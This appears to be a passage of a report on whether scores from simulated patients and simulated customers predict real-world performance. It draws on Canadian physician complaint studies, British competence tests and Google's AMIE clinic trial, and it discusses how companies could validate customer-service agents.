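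The remedy with the strongest evidence is to test the agent with people and not use those tests in training. Only tests with people showed that plain role-play had brought no noticeable benefit in one study, and that an agent trained to ask easy questions was asking programmers hard ones. Such tests let a developer notice overfitting and stop training in time, but they don't prevent it.

A developer needs only about 300 independent choices to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 58% from 50%, or more if each person makes several choices. In the invented shop example, 300 conversations with people at each stage would make the fall from 71% to 63% about twice its standard error. The developer could use unfamiliar simulators to decide which stages are worth the expense of testing with people. If the developer then chooses the version with the best result, a fresh group of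 people should test it, because the highest of several scores is usually a little too high by luck.

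## Follow-up studies of conduct after the test

In a follow-up study, researchers score people on a test and then record how they do in their ordinary work, sometimes for years. These studies provide the most direct evidence for extrapolation, because the later record comes from real patients or customers rather than from a second test.

### Canadian doctors and complaints from the public

Robyn Tamblyn, who had earlier measured how accurately standardized patients play their roles, led a study of whether examination scores predict complaints. In *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007) followed 3,424 doctors who took Canada's clinical skills examination between 1993 and 1996 and then practiced in Ontario or Quebec. In each of the 20 cases of this OSCE, a physician examiner watched the candidate with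 a standardized patient for 5 or 10 minutes and filled in a checklist. Examiners also scored communication in only three or four cases, such as one where a patient refused treatment for a terminal illness. Candidates lost marks for being condescending or judgmental, or for ignoring the patient's answers.

Regulators in both provinces investigate every written complaint about a doctor. The researchers counted complaints until March 2005, following each doctor for an average of 6.5 years. The regulators received 1,116 complaints and retained 696 as valid. About 17% of the doctors had at least one retained complaint. Most retained complaints ended in a warning, and no doctor immediately lost a license over one.

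Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on communication had 1.17 more retained complaints per 100 doctors a year. Their relative risk, adjusted for sex, specialty, province and country of training, was 1.38 (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.61). The table divides the doctors into quarters by communication score.

| Communication score | Doctors | Retained complaints | Complaints per 100 years of practice | Adjusted relative risk |
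|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 853 | 236 | 4.26 | 1.52 |
| Second quarter | 847 | 159 | 2.92 | 1.13 |
| Third quarter | 867 | 152 | 2.68 | 1.06 |
| Highest quarter | 857 | 149 | 2.51 | 1 |

Most of the difference is between the lowest quarter and everyone else. If that pattern is real, a licensing board could use the score to find doctors who need help but would learn little from comparing a good score with a very good one. However, a test found no significant departure from a steady trend (P = 0.25), so the risk may instead fall gradually across the whole range.

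The rest of the clinical examination did not predict complaints. The relative risk for a difference of two standard deviations in score was 0.98 for gathering information from the patient and 1.02 for solving the clinical problem. A section of the written examination on clinical decisions predicted complaints at least as well as the communication score, with a relative risk of 1.51, but adding the communication score still improved the prediction. The communication score correlated only weakly with the overall written score (0.14), so the standardized patients provided information that the written questions did not.

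In *The Quebec-Ontario Follow-up Study*, Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues compared the same doctors' scores with 12 measures of their work, mostly from Quebec billing records. The communication score was related to six of the 12 and the information-gathering score to one. For every increase of two standard deviations in communication score, women aged 50 to 69 were 28% more likely to have a screening mammogram, and patients who had stayed on new blood pressure treatment for two months were 20% less likely to stop it in the next four months.

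One of the six relationships was in the wrong direction, since male doctors with higher communication scores were more likely to prescribe antibiotics for viral infections, which antibiotics can't treat. The count of six also overstates the evidence because the investigators tested seven scores against the 12 measures, and 84 such tests would produce about four significant results by chance. Inspectors reviewed the practices of only 208 of the doctors and found 15 unsatisfactory, too few to show whether communication scores predict the result of a review.

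### Why the Limburg result does not contradict the Canadian one

In the experiment by Rethans and colleagues, Dutch doctors' scores in an examination had a correlation of about zero with their scores on the same cases in practice. A relative risk of 1.38 may seem to contradict this, but it corresponds to a very small correlation. The Canadian doctors had an average of 0.20 retained complaints each (696 / 3,424), and a drop of one standard deviation in communication score raised the expected number by about 17%. For rare events, approximately,

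correlation = ln(relative risk per standard deviation) × √(average number of events per person).

This gives 0.16 × √0.20, or 0.07. With 34 doctors, as in Limburg, chance often produces correlations as large as 0.3 in either direction, so a correlation of 0.07 could not have been detected. With 3,424 doctors, a correlation of that size is about four times its standard error and can be detected.

Such a small correlation can matter to a regulator responsible for thousands of doctors, but it is little help in predicting complaints against any one of them. At least 617 of the 853 doctors in the lowest quarter had no retained complaint. Tamblyn and colleagues estimate that there would have been 10% fewer complaints in total if doctors in the lowest quarter had received them at the same rate as the others.

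The two studies also measured different things. Rethans and colleagues counted the recommended questions and examinations that a doctor completed. This count resembles the Canadian score for gathering information, which did not predict complaints either. The studies therefore agree fairly well where their measures are most alike, and the positive Canadian result concerns how doctors behave toward patients.

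The Limburg doctors were established practitioners who had volunteered, so the group probably included few of the very weak communicators who had the most complaints in Canada. Rethans and colleagues also observed only four visits per doctor, while the complaint records covered years of work.

Both examinations based these scores on few cases. The Canadian communication score had a reliability of 0.41, and correcting for random error would raise the relative risk from 1.38 to about 1.65. Tamblyn and colleagues recommend scoring communication in 10 to 14 cases before using the score to pass or fail anyone, and the Medical Council of Canada has since increased the number.

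One weakness of the Canadian study is harder to correct because the researchers knew how many years each doctor had practiced but not how many patients each doctor saw. A doctor who rushes might score badly on communication and also see more patients in a year, which gives more people a chance to complain. The researchers think poor communicators are unlikely to seek out work that attracts complaints, but doctors who rush could receive more complaints without seeking out such work.

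### Other links between simulation scores and clinical work

A meta-analysis of literature up to February 2013 found 33 studies, with 1,203 participants in total, that compared simulation scores with workplace measures. Most participants were doctors in training. The average correlation depended on the workplace measure.

| Workplace measure | Studies | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
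|---|---|---|---|
| What the clinician did | 27 | 0.51 | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| How long it took | 7 | 0.44 | 0.15 to 0.66 |
| What happened to the patient | 5 | 0.24 | −0.02 to 0.47 |

A lower correlation for patients' outcomes is plausible because outcomes also depend on the illness, other staff and luck. But the confidence interval is so wide that the true correlation could be close to zero or to the one for clinicians' behavior. The studies averaged only 36 participants, and small studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published.

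The reviewers conclude that some well-supported tests could replace workplace assessment for selected procedural skills. Inserting a needle into a model takes nearly the same movements as inserting one into a patient. Taking a history from a patient who may be embarrassed or confused probably differs more from the simulated version, so 0.51 is not a safe estimate for conversations.

Evidence that simulation-based training improves patients' health is also limited. *Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education* finds mostly small, single-site studies with short follow-up, mainly in obstetrics and critical care.

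### The end of the American examination

Step 2 Clinical Skills, the American licensing examination with standardized patients, had a format similar to the Canadian one. Critics had objected to its cost and doubted that one day of testing could predict future practice. In January 2021, the program that ran the examination announced that it would not return after its suspension during the pandemic (USMLE, 2021).

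The organizers did not say that the examination had failed to predict doctors' work. In a podcast by USMLE (2021), David Johnson of the Federation of State Medical Boards said that no single factor had led to the decision to end it, and mentioned COVID-19, cost and perceptions of its value. The organizers had hoped to launch an appreciably better online version within 12 to 18 months, but concluded that they could not. They were also concerned about unreliable internet connections, supervision and equal access. Candidates had long complained about the fee and having to travel to one of a few cities.

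The decision to end the examination is therefore weak evidence for or against its validity. USMLE says that other licensing examinations still assess elements of communication and clinical reasoning, for example with computer-based cases and questions about communication, but it does not consider these a replacement. The Canadian results support that caution, since how well doctors communicated with standardized patients had little relation to their written scores. But the Canadian written examination was not designed to test communication, so the relation might be stronger for questions designed to do so.

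### British doctors under investigation

In Britain, the General Medical Council may test doctors after concerns about their work. *The GP tests of competence assessment* (Jayaweera, Potts and colleagues, 2018) analyzes the results of 153 general practitioners tested between 2010 and 2016. Each doctor took a written test of 120 questions, an OSCE with 12 stations, and a "simulated surgery" of ten consultations, in which the doctor stayed in one room and the examiner watched by video. The table gives average scores by the outcome of the investigation.

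| | In good standing (40 doctors) | Warnings or restrictions (50) | No longer registered (63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written test | 71.7% | 68.7% | 55.9% |
| OSCE | 82.0% | 74.9% | 58.4% |
| Simulated surgery | 69.7% | 62.0% | 45.8% |

The test results helped to determine these outcomes, so the differences are weaker evidence of validity than they appear. Assessors used the results in a report with a recommendation. Case examiners then reviewed the report, sometimes before a tribunal heard the case. Scores on the simulated surgery had a correlation of 0.70 in absolute value with the case examiners' recommendations and 0.53 with the final outcomes. The correlation was stronger with the earlier decision, as would be expected if the scores had influenced it. Of the 63 doctors who were no longer registered, 42 had given up their registration during the process, and a bad result may have encouraged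 some of them to do so.

Jayaweera and colleagues recommend keeping the simulated surgery and dropping the OSCE, because only the simulated surgery significantly improved the prediction of outcomes when they accounted for the other tests. But the two partial correlations were 0.17 and 0.14 in size, and they acknowledge that the difference was not significant. To test whether either examination predicts unsafe practice, they would need a later outcome judged by people who had not seen the scores.

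### AMIE, from simulated patients to a clinic

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is a language-model system that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. Its developers refined it partly through conversations with patients played by AI, then compared it with primary care doctors in OSCEs with patient-actors, and finally tried it with real patients. The conversations with AI patients did not produce a score that could predict AMIE's results in the two later stages.

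AMIE gave better diagnoses and treatment plans than primary care doctors in tests with patient-actors. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, then tested it at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment while a physician watched the screen. They described their own complaints, whereas the participants in the experiment by Bean and colleagues worked from written scenarios. The patients' doctors received the transcripts, and 98 of the patients kept their appointments.

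Eight weeks later, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's suggestions established each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. That diagnosis was AMIE's first suggestion in 56% of cases, among its first three in 75%, and somewhere on its list of up to seven in 90%. Other physicians rated the diagnoses and plans from AMIE and from the patients' doctors without being told whose they were.

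| | Patient-actors | Real patients |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | AMIE better than doctors | No significant difference |
| Treatment plans | AMIE better than doctors | Similar overall, but doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective |
| Physicians' ratings of AMIE's conversations | High | Higher |
| Patients' or actors' ratings of AMIE's conversations | High | Generally lower, especially on trust |
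| How the doctors worked | Text chat only | In person or by telehealth, with medical records and AMIE's transcript |
| Model behind AMIE | Older | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Gemini 2.5 Flash |

AMIE's advantage over doctors disappeared in the clinic, but this does not show that the OSCE had overestimated AMIE. Doctors could only type in the earlier comparison, whereas in the clinic they could examine the patient and read AMIE's work. Their diagnoses in the clinic were therefore not independent of AMIE's. In 57% of the 44 surveys from doctors who had read the transcript or summary, they thought the chat had probably or definitely changed what they did.

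The same problem affects the 90% figure. For 52 of the 98 patients, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it often rested on the judgment of a doctor who might have seen AMIE's list. AMIE was somewhat more accurate for these patients, but the difference was not significant. The raters were also only partly blinded. They guessed whose plan they were reading in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were right (59% of all cases).

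Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the physicians' high ratings show that results with standardized patients carry over to real ones. But AMIE used a newer model in the clinic, which may have raised the ratings by itself. Testing the clinic's version with standardized patients too would be a better check, but it would show only whether that one system's results changed. To learn whether tests with standardized patients rank systems correctly, researchers would have to test several systems in both settings.

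The fall in patients' ratings is more informative because a better model should have raised them. Fewer than half of the real patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or found it honest and trustworthy. Trust was unsurprisingly higher in the simulations, since an actor reciting an invented illness has no private information to lose. A developer who relied on physicians' ratings would have missed this problem.

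Two real patients also departed from the reason they gave when booking, as an actor would not. One wanted to discuss pregnancy and the other mental health, and AMIE's conversations with them ended because the study excluded both topics. The study also excluded emergencies and required a computer, and its participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent-care patients.

The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. Zero stops in 100 conversations is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Supervisors spoke to three patients to clarify or correct something, in one case because AMIE had placed a past operation in the future. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which summarizes the later published version, reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats. Patients knew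 a physician was watching, which may have affected what they wrote.

Google Research announced the next stage, a nationwide randomized study with the health care provider Included Health, in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. Random assignment can provide the comparison group that the Boston study lacked.

### Scores with simulated customers and records of real service

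The experiments discussed so far include no equivalent of the Canadian study for customer-service agents. The experiments with role-players did not follow the agents into a working business, and *SimGym* concerned browsing. None of these studies shows whether an agent with a higher τ-bench score later resolves more real requests or receives fewer complaints. Companies may have the records to find out, since they can test an agent before launch and count its resolved requests afterwards.

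Such a study would have enough customers but too few agents. Tamblyn and colleagues compared thousands of doctors, while a company might have ten versions of an agent. With ten versions, an observed correlation of 0.5 between simulated and real success rates would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.9. The company would probably also launch only the versions that did well in simulation, which would weaken the correlation. A correlation of 0.5 across all versions would be only about 0.33 among the half that scored better in simulation.

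A company could learn more by comparing kinds of request instead of versions of the agent. It might calculate one agent's success rate with simulated and real customers for each of 200 kinds, such as exchanges, late deliveries and lost passwords. A correlation of 0.5 would have a confidence interval of about 0.4 to 0.6. The comparison would show whether the simulated results predict which requests real customers will have trouble with, though not whether they predict which agent is better.

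To compare two agents, the company can randomly assign real customers to them, which medical regulators can't do with patients and doctors. The agents would then serve similar customers, so a difference in their results could not come from one of them getting easier requests. As in the British study, knowing which agent did better in simulation could bias the people who decide whether a request was resolved, so the company should not tell them.

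How long the comparison takes depends on which outcome the company measures. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a resolution rate of 75% from one of 71%, it needs about 1,900 conversations per agent. If customers complain after 3 in 1,000 conversations with one agent and 1.38 times as often with the other, it would need about 43,000 conversations per agent for the same chance of detecting the difference. Complaints may still be worth counting, because a customer can report receiving the wrong parcel after the agent has recorded the request as resolved.
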